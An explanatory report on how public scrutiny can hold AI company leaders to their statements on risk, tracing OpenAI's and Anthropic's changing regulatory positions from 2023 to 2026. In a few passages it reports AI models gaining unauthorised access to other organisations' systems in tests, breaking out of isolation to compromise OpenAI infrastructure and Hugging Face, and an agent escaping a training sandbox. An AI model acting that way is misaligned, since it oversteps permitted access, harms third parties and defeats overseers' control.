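# Holding AI executives to their public statements about risk

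## Who makes statements about AI risk and how public scrutiny could hold them to account

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their leaders often make risk statements, which tell legislators and the public how dangerous the technology is, what rules it needs or what their companies will do about it. Some of these statements change. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he supported licences for certain AI models, but two years later he told senators that government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew reported in *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate*.

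Altman broke no law by changing position. Only pressure from customers, staff, investors, voters or legislators who notice and mind could restrain a leader from doing so. This pressure, which needs no legal penalty, is called reputational accountability.

### The companies and their leaders

Five American developers matter most here. Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, owns xAI. At Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations in August 2026 and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also grades Mistral in France and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud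 and Z.ai, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Who owns these companies affects who can punish them. Google's parent and Meta have had public shareholders for years. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Anthropic filed to do so in October, and Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027.

### What they say, to whom, and what it can cost

Testimony carries the most legal weight. Knowingly making a false statement about a material fact to a congressional committee can be a crime, even in unsworn written answers. But much of what executives tell Congress about AI is forecasts and advice, and a witness who sincerely gives opposite advice in different years has not lied.

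Companies also make statements about AI risk in legally required documents. The newest example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission, so the company has a strong reason to list whatever might go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called this disclosure part of an unusually candid warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing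 the danger down to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4. Regulators, customers, researchers and companies' own staff read these documents. Until recently, a company that removed a line from its framework risked only embarrassment. That changed in part in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek civil penalties from those that do not follow their own, though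 a company may still rewrite its framework.

Voluntary commitments are public promises, made to a government or to the public, and breaking one carries no legal penalty in itself. The best known are those that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) identifies as their key design flaw. The consequences of breaking one depend on how the public and the next administration respond.

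Companies present their lobbying positions to lawmakers and officials, sometimes publicly and sometimes in meetings that leave no transcript. In June 2026, Altman publicly urged Congress to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Federal law requires lobbyists to disclose their spending and the bills they worked on, and they can be penalized for false reports. Lobbyists don't have to report which side they took, so a company can switch sides without its reports showing the change.

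Essays and posts are the easiest statements for executives to abandon. They address the public, though some are also aimed at a particular audience. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 1 December 2026) describes a public letter in which Amodei again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier developers. If he later reversed himself, he would face no fine, but he would lose some credibility with the people who had believed him.

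### Belief, position, promise, conduct

Four things can change between one statement and the next, and critics who treat these changes alike will accuse honest people and fail to hold others to account.

A belief about danger is an estimate, and estimates should change with the evidence. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and he would have broken no commitment if he said 5% next year. It would be stranger if a leader's estimate had stayed the same through the last three years of AI progress.

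A speaker's position on policy also depends on their views of regulators, rivals and costs, so it can change while their belief about danger stays the same. Altman gave an explanation of this type in 2025, when he said he was more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". That may be true, but the same explanation would fit any reversal, because it includes no event or evidence that an outsider could check. In a better explanation, the speaker would say what they learned and when, and would give the same account to every audience. The explanation would also be more credible if the change went against the company's interest.

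It is hard to tell whether executives' warnings about AI serve their companies' interests. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their own systems in September 2026, ABC News asked what they had to gain, in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A warning can reduce a company's sales, but it can also advertise the power of its product or help it write the rules for its competitors. Economists call their model of this situation "cheap talk". In it, an informed speaker sends free messages to a listener who cannot verify them. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gives two standard results. As the interests of the speaker and listener diverge, the messages carry less information, until they carry none. But when the two deal with each other repeatedly, the speaker may become more honest in order to build credibility. The second result is the theoretical case for keeping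 a record of executives' statements, which lets listeners judge speakers by what they said before.

An executive who breaks a promise needs a different defence from one who changes a belief. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. Some voluntary commitments barely qualify. People make promises so that others can rely on them when circumstances change, so changed circumstances alone cannot excuse breaking one. A pause pledge, for example, is a company's promise to stop developing or releasing a model if stated safeguards are not in place. An engineer who took a job because of such a pledge, or a legislature that held off writing a law, has already given something up by relying on it.

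A company might defend breaking a promise by showing that keeping it would now cause the harm it was meant to prevent, or by pointing to a condition it wrote in from the start. Competitor clauses, which let a company relax a promise if rivals do not keep to a similar one, are an example of such conditions, and Anthropic's framework has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A competitor clause is only as credible as the procedure for deciding when it applies, so a company that makes this decision alone has promised almost nothing.

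A company can change its conduct without saying so, until what it does no longer matches its public statements. The Future of Life Institute lists this gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI among its main findings.

### From a record to a consequence

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a standard, judge whether they met it and impose sanctions if they did not. Criticism alone is therefore not enough. The paper lists seven mechanisms of accountability, including courts, funders and markets. Public reputation is the one that can still operate when the other six are missing. The paper separates it from market accountability, which is the power of investors and consumers to take their money elsewhere. The definition of reputational accountability given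 above covers both, because a customer who leaves over a broken promise is reacting to a reputation.

Public scrutiny can hold a company to account for a reversal only if several steps happen in order, and any of them can fail. Someone has to record the first statement, and someone has to compare it with a later statement or with what the company did. The comparison then has to get publicity, and an audience that the company needs has to notice it. Finally, the company has to change something in response.

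Hearings have transcripts, but most lobbying meetings do not. For promises, the record usually omits what the company did afterwards. Two years after the White House commitments, for example, researchers still found it highly uncertain, from public information, what companies had done to fulfil them. Companies publish their own accounts, as Anthropic (2025) does in its Transparency Hub, but this means the company under examination writes the record. Frameworks are also hard to track because each new version replaces the old one. Anthropic's has a changelog going back to September 2023, which makes its changes easier to trace.

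Comparing an executive's statements can suggest a contradiction where there is none. Licensing means that a company needs a government permit, which can be withdrawn, to build or offer certain systems. Prior approval means that a government clears each model before release. A person could consistently favour licensing and oppose prior approval, so anyone who compares Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimony first has to establish that he was talking about the same thing. Accusers can also get facts wrong. Grant and Keohane recall that in 1995 Greenpeace accused Shell of planning to sink a drilling rig with 5,000 tons of oil aboard. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount of oil.

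Publicity is probably the least scarce of the things public scrutiny requires. The Future of Life Institute counts the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* among the outlets that covered its December 2025 grades. But the press is less likely to cover a small revision, such as a changed clause in the appendix to a policy.

Getting the right people to notice is harder. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to behaviour that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. At Anthropic, outside investors could do little except sell their shares anyway. According to its prospectus, a company that the co-founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust of financially disinterested trustees elects the majority of the board. Legislators have more power but have been slow to use it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on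 safety* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needed to slow down. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes such warnings meeting political intransigence in Washington. If Congress does not act on the warnings, it seems unlikely to punish anyone for withdrawing them.

Staff may be the audience whose support companies most need. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that Google responded by announcing that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. But the Future of Life Institute counts Google DeepMind among the companies that dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. A 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause giant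 AI experiments had less effect. It contributed to discussion of regulation and auditing, but no pause followed.

### When the prospect of exposure deters

Accountability works after the fact, Grant and Keohane point out, but the anticipation of sanctions can stop people beforehand. A simple condition captures when. Let *p* be the chance that a reversal comes to the notice of people who will react, *C* what their reaction would cost the company, and *G* what the company gains by reversing. Scrutiny deters the reversal only if

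*p* × *C* > *G*.

In an invented example, a company would gain $200 million by dropping a promise, and a full public reckoning would cost it $500 million in lost customers and staff. If recording, comparison, publicity and notice each have an 80% chance of happening once the step before has happened, the chance of all four, *p*, is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The expected cost is then about $205 million, slightly more than the gain, so the company keeps its promise. If the company then moves the matter into private meetings, and the chance of a usable record falls to 50% while the other three chances stay the same, *p* drops to about 26% and the expected cost to $128 million, so the company drops the promise. Public anger alone could restore deterrence only by raising the cost of exposure above about $780 million.

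Actual gains may be far larger than these. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns promises between states, uses "audience costs" to mean the reputational damage of breaking one's word. It concludes that where the gains from cheating look enormous, credible reassurance may require costs much larger than typical audience costs. The argument applies fairly well to companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so a reversal that raised revenue by 2% would bring in about $336 million more each quarter.

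A company can also lose business by keeping its word, which adds to *G*. In February 2026, President Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to agree that its models could be used for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its executives' statements have drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and could lead to investigations or worse treatment in government contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). One audience would punish a company in that position for backing down, while another, which has more contracts to award, punishes it for standing firm.

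The condition also does not account for motive. If *p* and *C* are high enough, they will deter honest reversals as well as cynical ones, including by a leader who has looked at new evidence and ought to say so. Critics can avoid this only by criticizing leaders who explain why they changed their minds less harshly than those who quietly drop a promise.

### Learning to say less

A company can avoid this scrutiny more easily by saying nothing about AI risk, which leaves critics with nothing to compare. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies say publicly about AI, estimated that 62% acknowledged no AI risks. Few of those companies build frontier models, but the figure suggests that large companies are comfortable staying silent.

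Companies can avoid being held to account by being vague almost as well as by staying silent. Nobody can show that a company has crossed a threshold that has no number in it, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Fear of exposure may not be the reason, since these dangers are difficult to measure and an honest company might avoid numbers it could not defend. But the worry that scrutiny makes companies vague has some support from outside the industry. *The reputational basis of public accountability* treats accountability as a matter of managing reputation, and starts from evidence that measures meant to increase accountability often reduce it.

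Critics can weaken the incentive to stay silent by marking companies down for silence as well as for contradicting themselves. They can do this with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria used to score every company in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's index partly does this. Mistral has published no full safety framework, so it has no framework pledge to break, but it still came last in the index.

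## OpenAI on licensing and government approval, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's leaders have changed their answer several times on whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model. News summaries have reported some of these answers imprecisely, so the exact wording of both the question and the answer matters.

### May 2023: a licence the government could take away

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The senators wanted to discuss danger, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, opened it by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate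 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, 2023). Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" models.

Altman made his firmest proposal when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make. Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". He wanted each model to pass specific tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and gave the example of testing whether a model could copy itself and escape. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

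An agency that can withdraw a licence has a veto, but Altman did not say in that answer whether it would also have to approve each new model from a company that already held one. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* reported that he thought oversight should fall mainly on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. PBS's *Watch live* reported that IBM opposed a regulator just for AI and preferred rules for particular uses of the technology.

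Altman's written testimony is more cautious than his spoken answer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote only that the government "should consider" requiring companies to obtain a licence or register before they develop or release models above a "crucial threshold" of capability. Registration can mean no more than telling the government that a model exists. He did not propose a new agency or give a number for the threshold. In other respects, the written testimony goes further. Because it covers development as well as release, a company might need permission before it trains a model. Altman also asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work worldwide. He proposed that companies test their models internally and externally before release, against standards that a broad group of experts would keep up to date, and publish the results. His stated reason was that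 regulation should make AI safer while letting people have its benefits.

There are two versions of what Altman told the Senate in 2023, and the spoken one is stronger. Most press accounts quote only the spoken version. For example, Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, recalls a proposal for a federal agency to license and audit AI models.

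Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", a post by Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in most fields. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, able to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced models improve each year. They wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar". But they rejected stopping superintelligence altogether,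 which they thought would take something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

### May 2025: the question and the whole answer

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*, shows what Cruz said before asking the question that Altman answered with the word "disastrous". Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and that the European Union's rules had killed its technology industry. He praised the defeat of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he said would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration". California's legislature had passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans,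 but they would not have needed to wait for a permit. Cruz then asked how harmful it would be if America copied the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied. He then returned to Cruz's previous question, about how America could stay ahead of China. He said a country needs computing infrastructure, algorithms and data to make the best AI models, and must have all three. He said America gets its influence from products the world wants to use, such as iPhones and Google. In his view, "things can fall apart" if America's rules on training data are less competitive than other countries', or if it cannot build the infrastructure and the chips. He added that if American companies are prevented from building what people want, people will buy from a competitor who is "not stymied in the same way".

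He discussed rules for models only at the end. He was "nervous about standards being set too early", but did not object to a government body adopting standards once the industry had worked out what they should be. He said the industry was making quick progress on this and that "we need the space to innovate and to move quickly". The three other witnesses broadly agreed with him. Brad Smith of Microsoft added that states should not impose pre-approval either.

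Most of this answer is about chips, data and exports. Altman did not describe an approval process or say what one would have delayed. He came closer later in the hearing, when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI had a running joke about announcing a great new product that was "not available in the EU", because of the "long process before a model can go out" there. A delay of a few months does harm users. But the EU's AI Act did not require a regulator to approve general-purpose models before release, so even Europe did not have the system Cruz was describing.

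No one on the committee was asking for one either, as Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out straight afterwards. He asked whether self-regulation was enough. "No," said Altman. "I think some policy is good." Altman then gave the explanation about having learned how the world works, and compared AI with flying, where passengers trust the aircraft without testing it themselves. The comparison was odd from a witness who had just called prior approval disastrous, since a government regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers.

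Altman's other answers show how much government involvement he would accept. Senator John Hickenlooper asked whether independent evaluations, "done voluntarily", could help validate a company's own tests, and Altman called external testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop standards. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

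Some coverage overstated Altman's position. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* opens with a summary in which Altman calls it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out", but Cruz had asked about government approval. Because OpenAI tested its own models before release, it could oppose government approval without contradicting itself, whereas opposing all vetting would have conflicted with its own practice.

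Altman's emphasis did change after 2023. Goldman found that his 2023 testimony mentioned AI safety dozens of times and that such references were absent in 2025. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his prepared statement, was mostly about the future he expected AI to bring and what America would have to build to lead it.

### The first half of 2026: testing without approval

In the spring of 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, published a statement of OpenAI's goals and endorsed having an option to slow AI development. TechRadar took its headline, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", from the statement. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* said that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". A company could hold these aims while supporting or opposing almost any law.

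Altman was much more specific in June, when he visited Congress. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Compliance was voluntary, and Altman, who opposed any requirement for federal sign-off, wanted it to stay voluntary. He asked for money for the Commerce Department's testing work and for scientists there who knew about cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Stanciuc attributed this account to people familiar with Altman's message, so it is less certain than a hearing transcript. House Speaker Mike Johnson confirmed that he had met Altman and discussed a "light touch" framework.

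Stanciuc judged the June position consistent with OpenAI's earlier support for evaluation and disclosure and its resistance to pre-clearance. The June position closely matches the company's May 2025 position and is slightly more favourable to government testing. It is much harder to reconcile with the agency proposed in May 2023, which could have revoked a company's licence. OpenAI (2026) also published a public policy agenda on 3 June, with a section on the safety, security and accountability of frontier models.

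By the end of July, Altman had told reporters in Washington that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). This was consistent with his request in June, because a federal AI law doesn't have to require approval of models.

### September 2026: mandatory gates

On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to make national safety rules mandatory before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists what he wanted:

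- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules for reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment, meaning signs that a model is pursuing aims its developer did not intend
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment

Lehane also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protection for children who use chatbots. Newsom had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism", because states would build a national baseline that Congress could later turn into federal law. Critics noticed that Brockman was helping to fund a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited donations) that wants to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026,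 *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*).

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes OpenAI's call for binding rules as a reversal. The best evidence for this is the company's changed position on evaluations before release. In June Altman had argued against making companies wait for permission to release a model, and three months later Lehane wanted the law to make them pass an evaluation first. How far this reverses Altman's position depends on who decides whether a model has passed. If an official decides, the requirement amounts to prior approval. If the developer or a private assessor decides, it is a legal duty to do roughly the testing OpenAI said it already did. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published that autumn, asked governments to strengthen public institutions so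 that they could "conduct pre-deployment evaluations". That would put officials in charge of some of the testing, but would not by itself let them refuse a release.

The same paper gives a reason for wanting tougher rules. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that its investigations of this and other misaligned activity showed why the whole industry needed stronger standards. Unlike Altman's explanation in 2025, this one rests on an event that outsiders can check. It also recalls his 2023 example of a test for whether a model could escape.

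On 12 September, Altman endorsed an essay in which Amodei called for oversight and a slower pace, within hours of its publication, according to VandeHei and Allen in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A few days later he wrote that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down, though he insisted that pacing was not the same as stopping, Constantin reports in *Sam Altman* (2026). He also told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. He and Amodei warned world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026). On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would police themselves.

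### October 2026: accepting some harm

Altman gave Politico an interview a week after the White House accord. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. (The quotation in the headline is a paraphrase.) He would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he ruled out tolerating the gravest dangers, including people seriously losing control of AI.

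Altman's October position is closer to the 2023 post than the headline suggests. In that post, he, Brockman and Sutskever argued for strict rules on the most powerful systems and a great deal of freedom below that level. In October he made a similar distinction, saying he would tolerate ordinary misuse but not catastrophe. But a single model can present both risks, so a regulator would still need a way to decide which models deserve strict treatment.

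Altman also told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation. He described a view that the technology is so dangerous that only one lab should control it and distribute the benefits, and called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules applied only to frontier models. The two were addressing different issues, since a rule for frontier models need not leave the technology with a single lab.

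### November 2026: limits on intelligence itself

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published an OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also wrote that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (both principles quoted in Downes, 2026, under the same title). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

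Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had called stopping its development risky and probably unworkable. The two statements are compatible if Altman and Brockman still expect to build it safely, but the emphasis has changed considerably.

To measure progress, OpenAI proposes perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had suggested it as a shared metric a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that really came next, then

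perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a passage has three pieces and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so an upper limit on intelligence would be a lower limit on perplexity.

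Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a number and OpenAI has published its own scores. OpenAI calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But the score depends on the passage, so companies would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. A developer can also make a model more useful, and more dangerous, by giving it tools or more time to reason, without improving its perplexity. Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still bad at most jobs, so the score doesn't show by itself how capable a model is "relative to people".

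Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they don't say where to set that threshold, who would check that companies obey the limits, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In 2023 Altman had at least said who the enforcer would be. On the same day as the memo, Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, whereas OpenAI used its memo to ask the other labs to agree.

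The memo comes with some evidence of restraint. OpenAI says that in September an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it isolated, and that the company responded by halting training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". It argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that less cautious ones do not overtake them. That is a reasonable argument for a binding law, since companies under a voluntary agreement would still be tempted to get ahead by being less cautious. As of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws since Amodei's September essay.

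### OpenAI's explanation and its critics'

OpenAI has not published a full account of why its position changed, but its leaders have given partial explanations. Altman told senators in 2025 that experience had made him more afraid of overregulation. OpenAI wrote in its autumn 2026 paper that policy should "develop openly and repeatedly", starting with safeguards that most people accept and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. On this view, a sensible company should change its position over time.

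That explanation fits 2026, when the models became more capable, some of them broke out of their test environments, and OpenAI asked for more rules. It fits 2025 badly, because Altman asked for fewer rules that year even though models had become much more capable since 2023.

Critics tend to think Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear. Tech Brew noted that a different party was in power when he gave his second testimony, and that the government and the industry were both talking less about danger. The Democrat who chaired the first hearing was worried about AI, while the Republican who chaired the second was worried about China. The critics' view explains the change between 2023 and 2025 better than anything Altman has said about it. It explains less well why OpenAI called for mandatory rules in September 2026, under the same president whose voluntary testing Altman had defended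 in June.

A company that has just had a serious accident may have other motives for wanting its whole industry regulated. Stanciuc observed of Lehane's list that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made a harsher version of this complaint about Amodei's plan, calling it "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups cannot. The objection would also apply to some of OpenAI's requests, but much less to the rule Altman wanted in 2023, which would have covered only the few companies able to train frontier models.

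Another criticism of the November memo was that it would not bind anyone. Downes called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished there were someone who could do something about it. Downes is right about the memo as it stands, because a limit without a number or an enforcer cannot stop a release. Landymore's sarcasm is less fair, because OpenAI says it has already paused once. But OpenAI can put a number on its own first threshold without waiting for Congress or its competitors, and whether it does so is what to watch.

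The table sets out OpenAI's positions since 2023 in its own terms.

| Date | Venue | Rule proposed | What would trigger it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, spoken | An agency that grants and withdraws licences; safety tests before release; independent audits | Capabilities above a certain scale | Government must help to reduce the risks of more powerful models |
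| May 2023 | Written testimony for the same hearing | "Licensing or registration"; internal and external tests before release | A "crucial threshold of capabilities", with no number | Safety, while people keep access to the benefits |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI post, "Governance of superintelligence" | An international inspection body; possibly a cap on yearly progress | A threshold of capability or computing power | These systems will be more powerful than any earlier technology |
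| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | No prior approval; the government may adopt standards once the industry has developed them | None stated | Competition with China and room to move quickly |
| June 2026 | Meetings with members of Congress | Funding for federal testing; no mandatory approval | A model nearing release, with testing voluntary | The government needs more expertise to evaluate models |
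| 9 September 2026 | Post by Chris Lehane | Mandatory national rules, including evaluation gates | Deployment, under capability-based rules | Congress should set a national baseline |
| September 2026 | UN Security Council | Shared standards across countries | Frontier AI, with no threshold stated | AI could outpace human control |
| 5 October 2026 | Politico interview | No new rule; tolerate some misuse but not the worst risks | A serious loss of control, as the example of a risk to refuse | The benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it |
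| 30 November 2026 | Memo by Altman and Brockman | Shared limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards before each step | Successive capability thresholds, the first tied to whether people can monitor models | People must remain in control of the future |

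## Leaders of the other AI companies on regulation and slowing down

Like Altman, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, asked for strict rules in the spring of 2023. On 25 May he proposed licences for the most capable AI models. Five days later Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran a start-up called Inflection AI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zuckerberg did not sign it, and neither did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. These executives' positions have since diverged, and at least one other besides Altman has reversed his.

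### Dario Amodei, 2023 to January 2026

Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee as Altman on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after him. He warned that AI could make it easier to produce biological weapons and asked for government-funded tests of the most powerful models, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). In his written testimony, he compared near-future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. He said new models should have to pass safety tests before release, some run by national security experts in government. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy.

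A year later Amodei wanted lighter regulation. In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislature that it would support SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, only if legislators amended it. The company objected above all to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. It preferred that developers write their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. A compulsory test before release also means acting before any harm has occurred, so Anthropic had asked California to give up the kind of power that such a test requires. Perhaps Amodei trusted federal testers more than Californian ones.

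In 2025 Amodei defended the states' power to regulate AI. The House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. In June, Amodei attacked the ban in the *New York Times* and proposed a national transparency standard, which could then override state laws. The Senate struck out the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology advanced. In January 2026, Amodei still wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", in an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered.

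### From transparency to slowing down

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

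Amodei also explained the change. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so an early law might have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, then showed how serious a threat frontier models posed to cybersecurity. Unlike Altman in 2025, Amodei cited an event that can be checked. His explanation fits his position in 2024 well, but not his position in July 2023, when he was already asking for compulsory tests and comparing models to aeroplanes.

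Amodei, like Altman, asked for strict rules, then lighter ones, then strict ones again. Between their calls for strict rules, Altman told senators that requiring government approval would be disastrous, while Anthropic supported modest laws and helped to pass some of them.

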